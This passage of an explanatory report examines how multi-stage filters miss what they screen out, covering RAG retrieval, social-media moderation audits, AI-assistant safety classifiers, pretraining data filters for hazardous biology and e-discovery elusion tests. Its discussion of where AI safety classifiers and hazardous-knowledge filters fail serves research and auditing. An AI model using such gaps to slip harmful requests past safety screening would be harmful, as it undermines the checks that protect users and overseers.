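A system can also respond to a low score by searching again instead of declining to answer. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that repeats its searches until the context is sufficient. But a sufficiency check cannot determine whether the documents are true. If a retrieved page gives the wrong birth year for Bong, the evidence still counts as sufficient.

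### When the evidence is there and the answer is still wrong

Better retrieval cannot prevent every error. Even with all the labelled documents in its prompt, GPT-4.1 got 6.5% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions wrong, although human annotators confirmed that the documents contained what it needed. The open model Qwen3-32B got 16.75% wrong, more than a third of them because the documents were too long for it to process at once.

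On some datasets this kind of error is much more common. Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered only 67.5% of HotpotQA questions correctly when the context was sufficient. The rest were not all reading mistakes. Sometimes the retrieved source contradicted the dataset's official answer, and sometimes the model had all the facts but combined them wrongly. In many cases, the researchers could not tell what had gone wrong.

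Fetching more passages raises the chance of including the right one but also brings in more distractors, which lowered accuracy in the reranking experiments described earlier. Extra passages also make gaps harder to detect. When Chen, Hua and Xiao added the same 20 passages to both cases in each pair, RINSE's accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.4%.

A larger collection can have a similar effect. When Chen, Ma and colleagues added about 9.7 million web documents to their original 100,000, the share of evidence documents that Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked in its top five fell from 14.5% to 11.6%. Some of the new documents may have been useful but unlabelled, but the share of questions Qwen3-32B answered correctly also fell, from 10.4% to 7.1%. When BM25 retrieved the documents instead, that share rose from 3.5% to 5.4%, probably because the larger collection gave BM25 better estimates of which words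 are rare.

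## What do layered content-moderation systems let through unseen?

Users never see the documents that a RAG system's search misses, but they may see posts that a moderation system misses. Those posts don't reach the reviewers who would judge them. Large platforms usually combine several layers of checks, and each can uncover only certain mistakes.

| Layer | What it does | Mistakes it can uncover |
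|---|---|---|
| Matching | Compares a new post with material the platform has already judged | None, since a post unlike anything on file simply goes through |
| Cheap classifier | Scores every post | Violations that matching did not recognise |
| Stronger model | Examines posts that the classifier passes on | The classifier's false alarms |
| Human review | Judges posts that the models pass on | False alarms of both models |
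| User reports | Let viewers flag posts that are online | Misses by any earlier layer |
| Appeals | Let the owner of a removed post object | Wrongful removals |

The stronger model and the reviewers mostly see posts that an earlier layer flagged as suspicious, so the platform discovers missed posts mainly through user reports, and only if it looks at those reports.

### What appeals and reports can prove

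People who appeal or report are not typical of all users, so their complaints are a poor basis for estimating how many mistakes a platform makes, but they can still set limits on that number. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, derives these limits.

When a platform grants an appeal, it admits that the removal was wrong. If it removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals, at least 4.7% were wrong, and it has missed a target of at most 3% wrongful removals. It would still miss that target if a third of the reversals were goodwill gestures rather than admissions of error.

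Confirmed reports limit recall in a similar way. Let D be the number of posts the platform removes through its own detection, and C the number it first leaves online and then removes after a report, on the same evidence and under the same rules. There are at least C misses, so:

recall ≤ D / (D + C)

With a million removals and 140,000 confirmed reports, recall can be at most 87.7%. This ceiling holds however few people report violations, but it may be far above the true recall, and a platform that ignored every report would have a ceiling of 100%. The imaginary moderation system from the start of this report removes 750 posts and leaves 280 violations online. If users get 20 of those violations removed, the formula gives a ceiling of 97.4%, while the true recall is 72%.

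The ceiling also depends on complete records. If D leaves out violations that another team or system removed, the ceiling is too low and the platform looks worse than it is. Some confirmed reports may not be real misses, so Agarwal and colleagues reduce C by the largest share that could plausibly be mistaken.

Platforms often publish a *proactive rate*, the share of removed posts that they found before anyone reported them. This is D / (D + C), the same fraction as the ceiling. A low rate therefore proves that a platform's own detection misses a lot, but a high rate doesn't prove that detection works well, because neither D nor C includes violations that nobody found. The rate also rises when users give up reporting, since that lowers C.

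Facebook's figures for the European Union show how far a platform's proactive rate can exceed its recall. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compiles the reports that eight platforms filed for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported 171.8 million actions on its own initiative and 155,213 that followed users' notices of illegal content, which would make a proactive rate of 99.9%. It put the recall of its automated moderation at 52%. The two figures may not cover the same content, and the notices leave out ordinary reports that a post breaks Facebook's own rules, but the proactive rate alone would give a very different impression of how much the moderation catches.

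### TikTok's router

TikTok's Filter-And-Refine cascade begins with a *router*, which selects videos for a large multimodal language model. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the router compares each new video's embedding with those of *seed videos*, which are representative examples of high-risk content, and passes on the video if it is similar enough to one of them. The router drops 97.5% of traffic. The language model then gives each remaining video a probability of breaking a particular rule.

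In a live test on 12 kinds of violation, automatic moderation actions rose by an average of 41%, with increases of 22% to 66% for individual kinds. Precision also improved by 19%, so the new system removed more real violations than the old one.

But these results do not measure what share of all violations it finds. The 50,000 videos in the offline test set all came from the router's output, and the detailed results list only the increase in actions for each kind of violation. The paper does not report the router's recall, although its limitations section mentions a risk of missed detection. At 100 million uploads a day, the router would drop 97.5 million videos. If one in 10,000 of those broke the rules, 9,750 violations a day would get no further check from this system, and the published results would be the same.

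The closest thing to a recall figure comes from an earlier TikTok paper on the same method, *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested the method on three *trends*, or waves of similar harmful videos, with 120 to 225 videos each. Searching by similarity to the seeds found 96% to 100% of the videos, while the existing classifier found about 2% or less. The system could also respond to a new trend within a day, whereas retraining a classifier took five days on average.

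These are impressive results for violations that TikTok already knew about. Someone had noticed each trend and chosen seeds for it, so the test provides little evidence about videos that resemble no seed. Liang and colleagues also do not explain how they counted the videos in each trend. If the count included only videos that some system or person had already found, the true recall would be lower.

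The way TikTok maintains the seed bank does not fill this gap. Moderators pick some seeds by monitoring user reports, and a clustering program picks others from dense groups of similar videos. An unusual violation that nobody reports is therefore unlikely to become a seed. The system then adjusts seeds and thresholds based on precision, the share of retrieved videos that are violations. Precision doesn't count missed violations, so a seed that retrieves only violations gets a perfect score even if it finds ten and misses a thousand.

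### Hate speech on Twitter

Researchers have to examine posts regardless of whether a platform's systems flagged them to find out what those systems miss. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026) did this for Twitter, now X. It used a record of all 375 million public posts and reposts from one day in September 2022, which other researchers had collected about ten minutes after posting. Native speakers labelled 540,000 original posts in eight languages and four countries, with three people judging each post by Twitter's definition of hate speech.

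Two-thirds of the labelled posts were a random sample, and the rest were sampled to favour posts with more early likes, replies and reposts. The main result on removals uses the 240,000 random posts from the eight languages, of which 706 were hateful. Five months later, 144 of these (20.4%) were gone. This is an upper limit on what Twitter removed, because it includes posts that users deleted themselves. Only 8.6% disappeared because Twitter had suspended the account.

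Twitter did not seem to prioritize the worst hateful posts. Of 60 violently hateful posts, 12 (20%) were gone, the same share as for hateful posts overall. Posts that all three annotators had labeled hateful disappeared no more often than posts that only one had. By contrast, 56% of scams and 50% of adult posts were gone. After adjusting for differences between posts and accounts, hateful posts were about 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than other posts, a difference that could be due to chance.

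Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, after the posts were made but before they were checked. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the earlier management, which had about a month to act on the posts. They also cite a lower estimate from 2020, when 3.6% of hateful English posts were gone after a month, and leaked documents suggesting that Facebook removed about 5% of hateful content in 2021. A platform that removed only 5% could still have a very high proactive rate if it found nearly all of that 5% before anyone reported it.

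### What a review queue would miss

For the audit, the researchers also ran existing hate-speech classifiers on the labelled posts and found that no threshold gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, a 2025 language model since replaced by newer ones, caught much of the hate but flagged many harmless posts. The classifiers were better at ranking posts. On average across languages, the 3.2% of posts with the highest scores included about half of the hateful ones.

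If Twitter had sent exactly that 3.2% to human reviewers who never made a mistake, stage recall would have been 50%. The researchers estimate that about 225,000 of the roughly 98 million original posts a day in the eight languages were hateful. Reviewers would therefore have received about 3.1 million posts a day, and around 112,000 hateful ones would never have reached them. These figures are rough because 3.2% is an average over languages.

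About one post in 28 in such a queue would be hateful, even though hate would be 16 times as common there as on the whole platform. Reading every queued post once would take about 3,900 reviewers, each reading 800 posts a day. Outside the queue, about one post in 840 would be hateful, so someone who read a few hundred of them might well find none and conclude that the classifier had caught nearly everything.

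Differences between languages make a single cutoff even less reliable. The table gives the results for the 30,000 random posts in each language. *Average precision* measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the best conventional classifier ranked hateful posts above others. A random order would score about 0.003 on average.

| Language | Hateful posts | Gone after five months | Gone because of a suspension | Average precision |
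|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| French | 181 | 19.9% | 9.4% | 0.31 |
| Spanish | 97 | 17.5% | 6.2% | 0.28 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 9.4% | 3.1% | 0.21 |
| German | 74 | 16.2% | 9.5% | 0.12 |
| English | 58 | 25.9% | 12.1% | 0.11 |
| Arabic | 76 | 22.4% | 13.2% | 0.08 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 24.3% | 16.2% | 0.08 |
| Turkish | 151 | 23.2% | 4.6% | 0.02 |

The differences in removal are based on few posts and could be due to chance, but the differences in ranking are large. A Turkish queue would miss far more than a French queue of the same length.

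### Is the limit money or technology?

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate stays online because of how platforms spend their money, not because detection is too weak. They support this with a simulation in which reviewers work through the posts that rank highest on hate score and early engagement combined. Three people judge each post, at 100 posts an hour.

With the number of reviewers Twitter reported in 2023, human review would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful posts across six languages. English, French and German users would have had some protection, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese users would have had almost none. Preventing 80% across all eight languages would take about 21,700 reviewers and cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. Doing so for English alone would cost 1.3% of revenue, compared with a maximum fine of 10% under Britain's Online Safety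 Act.

Reviewers can prevent most of the measured exposure at low cost while missing most hateful posts, because engagement is concentrated in a small share of them. Two-thirds of hateful posts got no response in their first ten minutes, and 11% of hateful posts drew 80% of the engagement. Finding 80% of all hateful posts would cost 16.6% of revenue.

The simulation overstates how much engagement review could prevent, because it ranks posts partly by their engagement in the first ten minutes and then counts that same engagement as prevented. Real reviewers could prevent only later engagement, and they would have to predict which posts would spread.

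The Spanish results fit the researchers' conclusion, since the classifier ranked Spanish posts comparatively well but there were too few reviewers to use the ranking. The Turkish results fit it less well because the classifier's average precision was 0.02. Reviewers would have to read a huge number of harmless posts to find the hateful ones, and a better classifier would directly reduce the cost of that review. Spending more on reviewers can make up for weak detection, but the amount needed depends on how weak the detection is.

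### Unlabelled posts on Bluesky

In a September 2026 benchmark, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues compare a working moderation system with human judgement on Bluesky, a smaller network. They collected 4,000 posts and judged each by Bluesky's definitions. A post counts as "unsafe" if it should carry a warning label such as "nudity" or "threat". Bluesky allows some of this content if it has the right label, so not all unsafe posts should be removed.

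In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers judged 2.7% unsafe. Bluesky's system had labelled only 12% of the unsafe posts, though every label it had applied was correct. The 12% is based on about three posts out of 25, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. Even at 30%, the system would have missed most unsafe posts.

The researchers also looked directly for missed posts. They took 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled and searched 40 million others for the most similar posts without a label. Of the 1,000 they found, 34.6% were unsafe. That rate doesn't apply to the whole platform, because they chose these posts for their resemblance to known violations. But this search found unsafe posts about 13 times as often as random sampling did, which shows that missed posts can be easy to find. The method cannot find violations that don't resemble anything Bluesky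 has already labelled.

Fixed thresholds may explain some of the misses. Bluesky sends images to a commercial classifier and applies a label when a score reaches a set level, such as 0.96 for self-harm. An image that scores 0.95 gets no label from that rule. Majumdar and colleagues point out that this happens even when the violation would be obvious to a person.

General-purpose models caught far more unsafe posts. Given Bluesky's full policy, Gemini 3.5 found 67% of the unsafe posts in the random sample, but only 55% of the posts it flagged were unsafe. Checking the 4,000 posts cost up to $49, or about 1.2 cents each. At that price, checking all of the roughly 3.7 million posts Bluesky had each day during the study would cost about $45,000 a day, so a platform might still want a cheaper model to screen posts first.

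### What European law makes platforms publish

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must give these figures for each official EU language. The Act does not define accuracy. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) explain that the ordinary meaning is inadequate because, if 1% of posts break the rules, a system that removes nothing is 99% accurate. They argue for using precision, which reflects the protection of free expression, and recall, which reflects the protection of people from harmful content.

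The European Commission later adopted a standard template for reporting accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". Rechecking a sample of what it removed lets a platform estimate precision but not recall, which also depends on the violations it left online.

The table gives the figures that platforms reported for the second half of 2025, as Trujillo and colleagues compiled them. The last column is a calculation from the other three. If A is accuracy, P precision and R recall, and all three come from the same test sample, then the share of violations in that sample is:

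(1 − A) / (1 − R + R × (1 − P) / P)

The numerator is the share of all items the system got wrong. The denominator is the number of mistakes, both misses and false alarms, per violation in the sample.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations in the test sample |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less |
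| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

If TikTok's three figures come from one sample, about 96% of the items in it broke the rules. An ordinary sample of TikTok videos would not contain so many violations, so this one would consist mostly of content that moderation had already picked out. The reported recall of 93.8% would then be a poor measure of what the platform misses. The same applies to X and Pinterest. Snapchat's figures cannot all come from one sample, because its precision and recall would mean an accuracy of at least 89%, which is higher than the accuracy it reported. Platforms may have averaged results over languages or countries.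 If so, the calculation does not hold, but the overall figures are still hard to interpret.

Facebook, Instagram and YouTube report the lowest recall for ordinary user content, and their figures imply the most realistic share of violations. Their recall may look worst because they came closest to measuring it correctly. YouTube's figures also support the warning about accuracy, because they describe a system that is 98.9% accurate but finds only about one in 670 violations.

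The breakdown by language was also incomplete. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither breakdown. Detection varied widely between languages on Twitter, so an overall figure can hide a language in which the system finds very little.

Outsiders cannot easily check recall against user reports either. Platforms record their moderation decisions in both a public EU database and their own reports, and the two should agree. For actions that followed users' notices of illegal content, Snapchat listed 1.76 million actions in the database and 2,961 in its report. X listed none in the database and 388,095 in its report.

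Another weakness, Agarwal and colleagues point out, is that the rules allow a platform to define accuracy as the share of its decisions not overturned on user appeal. A platform could then raise this figure by granting fewer appeals, and missed posts would not affect it. The law also does not require platforms to set a target in advance, so there is no promised level of recall against which to judge a count of confirmed misses.

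### Filters on requests to AI assistants

Developers also train classifiers to screen what people ask an AI assistant and what it answers. In a staged version, a small classifier checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger model, which decides whether to block them. The *escalation rate* is the share of exchanges that the small classifier sends on, and the *wrongful-refusal rate* is the share of harmless requests that the system blocks.

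Neither the escalation rate nor the block rate measures how many harmful requests the system misses. If the first stage escalates 10,000 of a million requests and the second blocks 600, staff can read all 600 to see how many were harmless, but any harmful requests among the 990,000 that were not escalated look like ordinary use. On a social network, other users may report a harmful post, but a conversation with an AI assistant is usually private.

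Majumdar and colleagues tested two classifiers of this kind on Bluesky posts and compared each with the general-purpose model it was built from. Llama Guard 4 was trained on a fixed list of harms, while Shieldstral was designed to follow whatever policy it is given.

| Model and policy | Random posts flagged | Unsafe random posts caught | Posts from trusted organisations flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
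| Llama Guard 4, own policy | 11.5% | 42% | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 7.5% | 50% | 4.5% |
| Llama 4, Bluesky's policy | 6.7% | 83% | 2.0% |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's policy | 34.2% | 96% | 7.3% |
| Mistral, Bluesky's policy | 9.7% | 88% | 1.6% |

The researchers had judged every post from the trusted organisations safe, so all the flags in the last column are false alarms. These results show that a classifier can lose much of its recall when applied to a different kind of content or a different policy. They do not measure how well the classifiers do the job they were made for, because social media posts are not requests to an assistant.

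Majumdar and colleagues call two safety classifiers, Llama Guard and Shieldstral, ineffective because so many of their flags are wrong. For an early stage, though, false alarms matter less than the shares of unsafe posts and of all posts that it passes on to the next stage. Llama Guard passes on a smaller share of the unsafe posts than Llama 4 and a larger share of all posts. Shieldstral passes on two more unsafe posts than Mistral, in a sample with only about 25, but it passes on three and a half times as many posts overall.

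## What is lost when filtering happens before a model is trained?

Classifiers that screen requests to an AI assistant run after the model is trained. Developers also filter earlier, when they choose the text and images a model will learn from. In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. If a filter drops a page before pretraining, the model learns nothing from it.

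Losses from filtering training data are the hardest to see because users see only the finished model. If it answers a question about a rare disease badly, they can't tell whether a filter dropped the relevant pages, the web never had them, or the model failed to learn from them. People whose pages were dropped have no reason to complain, since the pages are still on the web. The developer can find out whether the filter dropped useful pages only by examining the discarded data, and has to train the model further to repair the loss.

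People outside the team that filtered the data often can't check what was removed. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of the documentation for 41 models, notes that being able to download a model does not guarantee access to its training data. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that filtering a public dataset influences every model trained on it, even if their developers don't know about the filter.

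### From the web to a training set

Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The filters that need the least computation usually run first. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a pipeline that began by checking page addresses against a list of 4.6 million blocked domains. Its developers found that commonly used lists wrongly blocked popular blogging platforms and pop culture sites.

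Later filters examine the text itself. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied several standard such filters to a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The table's first three rows show single filters, and the last two show whole pipelines.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|---:|
| Language | Pages that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
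| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| Common words | Pages with at least two uses of words such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these three filters and similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages, without duplicates, that a quality classifier scores highly | 2.1% |

A *quality classifier* is a small model trained to recognise text like the examples its developers consider good. Its target items are pages that would improve the model later trained on the filtered text, and nobody can reliably identify these pages just by reading them.

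### The word list behind C4

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined what one filter had removed from C4, a dataset used to train early language models such as T5. The filter deleted every document that contained any word from a list originally compiled to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. The researchers built a version of C4 without this filter and compared the two versions.

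The word blocklist removed 8% of the documents (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of the tokens (42 billion of 198 billion). The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the rest about 430, probably because longer documents have more chances to include a listed word.

The researchers then sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a small sample of these that the researchers read, 22% of the documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

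The blocklist removed 42% of documents that a dialect model classed as African American English and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it classed as White-aligned English. The model was trained on tweets, so it may be less accurate on web pages, and it classifies the text, not the author.

The total number of removed documents would not have shown this difference. African American English made up only 0.07% of the finished dataset, or about 255,000 documents. A removal rate of 42% means the list deleted another 185,000 or so, less than 1% of everything it removed.

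Dodge and colleagues advised against using word lists to filter data, partly because text can be hateful without containing any listed word. They expected models to do worse on text from and about the affected groups, but did not train any models to test this. Their analysis also leaves out the roughly 700 million English documents that C4's other filters removed.

### A filter for images and captions

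Image models learn from pictures paired with text from the same web page. Many of these texts are useless as descriptions, so developers often filter the pairs with CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns the image and the text into an embedding each. Closer embeddings are supposed to mean that the text describes the image better, so the filter drops pairs whose similarity is below a threshold.

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited this filter on 12.8 million pairs from DataComp, a public benchmark for building image datasets. They set the threshold to keep the top 30%, as earlier work had done, and compared how often different kinds of pairs passed.

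Pairs with English text passed 48% of the time. Since English pairs made up 35.5% of a random sample, pairs in all other languages together must have passed only about 20% of the time. CLIP was trained on English captions, so it may give a Thai caption a low score even when the caption is good.

The researchers also ran face-analysis software on a sample of images. Among about 11,000 images with a single face, there were 42% more faces labelled male than female before filtering and 64% more afterwards. Hong and colleagues use the term *exclusion amplification* for cases like this, where the filter removes a larger share of groups that were already underrepresented. But when they grouped faces by similarity to a reference set of photographs, the group closest to white faces, which was by far the largest, passed the filter less often than the groups closest to Black and Latino faces.

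Software guessed the gender and race labels. The study also can't separate the effect of the filter from differences between websites, such as how carefully they describe their images.

The filters also kept material that should have been removed. DataComp's developers had already filtered for sexual content, but the researchers still found sexually explicit text in 211 of about 400,000 pairs. Eleven of these also passed the CLIP filter. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers checked only English text from websites already classed as adult or violent and did not look at the images.

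### Removing hazardous knowledge on purpose

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage safety filter meant to keep hazardous biology out of language models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The first stage checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data, and the rest went to a classifier. As in moderation, the first stage leaves in place whatever it doesn't flag, so an early error is a hazardous document that stays in the training data because it contains too few listed terms.

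The list flagged 8.42% of about 410 million pretraining documents and 9.36% of the documents for *annealing*, a shorter final training phase with more specialised text. On a labelled test set, it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, and 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. But the test set was mostly scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, so the list could catch a smaller share of the hazardous documents among ordinary web pages. The researchers did not measure the share it caught in the real training data because labelling enough documents would have been too difficult.

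Precision on the real data was probably much lower than 44%. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would have removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents, about one in nine of those the list flagged. The researchers usually set the threshold at 0.0105 instead, preferring to remove too much rather than too little.

The researchers then trained models with different combinations of filters. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly. In the stricter test, the model scores each possible answer without seeing the others. Random guessing would score 25% on both tests of hazardous topics.

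| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Hazardous topics, multiple choice | Hazardous topics, stricter test | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List only | List only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List only | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

All three filters brought the stricter score close to the level of guessing, suggesting they caught most of the relevant documents, at least on the topics tested. General scores hardly changed. Using the classifier to rescue flagged documents seemed to raise general scores by about two points, but each row is a single model, so such a small difference could be due to chance. Even the filter that used the classifier throughout added less than 1% to training computation.

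The general tests are a poor measure of what the filter wrongly removed. The discarded documents included public-health papers, an article about oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic and a Wikipedia page about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that their filters probably have a high false-positive rate. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) explains that keywords work badly for such subjects because hazardous and harmless knowledge share much of their vocabulary and many concepts.

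### Accuracy and cost in newer work

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove a model's medical knowledge while keeping its knowledge of biology, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. Removing tokens allows a model to learn from the rest of a page that mentions medicine only briefly.

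The classifiers' reported accuracy figures are F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). The document classifier scored 0.941 on educational web pages and the token classifier scored 0.894. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.941 would mean that the classifier missed about 6% of medical documents and about 6% of what it removed was not medical. The labels came from other AI models, so these scores partly measure agreement with those models.

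The largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on medical exams after either kind of filtering. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but did not affect other sciences. To test sensitivity to classifier errors, the researchers flipped some labels at random, and even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Lowering the threshold can compensate by removing more text, but it also made the models worse at everything else.

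Other classifiers are far less precise. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) audited a safety classifier that rates documents from "safe" to "severe". Of 975 documents rated severe, only 2.7% were severe, and 61% were harmless, including source code and safety data sheets. The project added commentary to flagged documents instead of deleting them. Deleting everything rated severe would have removed about 36 less serious or harmless documents for every severe one. The audit sampled only documents with high scores, so it can't show how many harmful documents the classifier missed.

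Evidence is mixed on how much further training would restore a lost subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of related text. This resistance is useful against attackers, but it would also make it harder for a developer to restore a useful subject removed by mistake. In *DETER* (2026), by contrast, the largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The style and vocabulary of medical papers may be much easier to relearn than the facts needed to answer questions.

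### Testing a filter before the main training run

To check a filter, a developer has to keep the discarded documents, along with their scores and the rule that removed each one. People can then label a random sample large enough to include some wrongly removed documents, even if these are rare. Labeling will reveal obvious mistakes like the basketball page, but not whether a document would have improved the model.

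Developers can measure a filter's effect by training two small models that differ only in whether the filter was applied. They should repeat the comparison with different random starting points, since two runs on the same data also give slightly different results. *DataDecide* (2025) trained models on 25 datasets with different sources and filters. The ranking of datasets at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better of two datasets at a billion parameters about 80% of the time.

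The tests have to cover the subjects that the filter may have removed. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 10,000 questions concern one of these subjects, and accuracy on them falls from 60% to 30%. The overall score drops by only 0.15 percentage points, which could easily be mistaken for random variation.

Benchmarks can also make a filter look better than it is. *Gaperon* (2025) hid benchmark questions among ordinary web documents and found that one widely used quality classifier ranked them very highly. Keeping only the top 5% of documents would make the questions about 20 times as common in the training data. A model trained on that data could score higher because it had already seen the questions.

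### What small models cannot show

A filter that improves a small model can make a larger one worse, so a developer who tests only on small models may keep the wrong filter. Mohri and colleagues trained models of different sizes on their 670-million-token sample and on the five filtered versions. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on four of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long it was trained. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered text.

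Unfiltered text has an advantage only after a great deal of training. The researchers project that, for the whole of Common Crawl, this advantage would appear at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. This projection is uncertain because their largest experiments used only 10 billion of the archive's 240 trillion tokens. They mainly measured how well models predicted ordinary text, so their results are not an argument against safety filters.

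Some losses can't be measured in small models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that small models' benchmark scores are often noisy or no better than guessing. Rathi and Radford's smaller models did so badly on medical exams, even when trained without a filter, that the exams could not be used to measure what the filter had removed.

Rathi and Radford measured how well their smaller models predicted medical text and found that filtering had a greater effect as models grew. An unfiltered model could match the 1.8-billion-parameter token-filtered model on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the training computation. Comparing only small models would therefore understate how much medical knowledge the filter removes from a larger one. But they warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous subject from the few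 documents that a filter misses.

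## How can an auditor estimate what was screened out?

An auditor can most directly estimate what an early stage lost by examining a random sample of what it discarded. Lawyers have long done this. In many lawsuits, each side has to hand over the relevant documents it holds, which can mean searching millions of emails. In *technology-assisted review* (TAR), a model ranks the documents, lawyers read the highest-ranked ones, and nobody reads the rest. The other side will want to know how many of the unread documents are relevant, and a court may order the side that holds them to answer.

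### The elusion test

To run an *elusion test*, the auditor labels a random sample of the screened-out items. The share of target items in the sample is an estimate of the *elusion rate*, the share of all screened-out items that are in fact targets. If the system found F targets and screened out D items, and the elusion rate is e, then it missed e × D targets and:

recall = F / (F + e × D)

Doctors use much the same arithmetic to correct for verification bias, but the auditor picks the items at random instead of relying on whichever cases someone chose to check.

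ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, from an association of specialists in electronic evidence, gives an example with 150,000 documents. Lawyers have read 50,000 and found 4,000 relevant ones. They then sample 1,078 of the 100,000 unread documents and find 3 relevant ones. That is 0.28%, or about 280 missed documents in total, so the estimated recall is 93%. The estimate is uncertain because it is based on only three relevant documents. Its *95% confidence interval*, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples, runs from 0.06% to 0.81%, which corresponds to 60 to 810 missed documents and a recall of 83% to 99%.

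The lawyers chose the sample size based on the recall they wanted to prove. To show a recall of at least 75%, they could have missed at most 1,333 documents, or 1.33% of the unread ones. They expected an elusion rate of about 0.65%, and 1,078 is the smallest sample that would put the top of the interval at 1.33% if that estimate was right.

Whether a standard sample size is large enough depends partly on how many relevant documents the search has already found. Suppose lawyers sample 383 of 100,000 unread documents and find 5 relevant ones, which suggests they missed 400 to 3,000. If they had already found 30,000 relevant documents, recall is at least 91%. If they had found only 4,000, recall could be as low as 57%.

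A low elusion rate can go with poor recall. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, warn against treating an elusion rate of 3% as a recall of 97%. In their example, a collection of a million documents has 100,000 relevant ones, and 5% of the 900,000 discarded documents are relevant. The elusion rate is 5%, but 45,000 relevant documents are missed, so recall is 55%. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, give the extreme case. If 1% of a collection is relevant, a search that finds nothing has an elusion rate of 1% and a recall of zero.

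### Losses outside the discard pile

The elusion test covers only items that the early stage screened out. If the auditor assumes that the later stage judged all the remaining items correctly, the resulting recall estimate will usually be too high.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives a hypothetical example in which lawyers mark 250,000 documents as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and leave 4 million unread. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 of them are relevant. If the lawyers' labels are correct, recall is 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. But samples of the documents they read show that only 225,000 of those marked relevant are actually relevant, as are 300,000 of those marked irrelevant. Recall is then 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. The model passed 525,000 of the 605,000 relevant documents to the lawyers, a stage recall of 87%. The lawyers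 recognised 43% of those, so 76% is not the recall of either stage or of the whole process.

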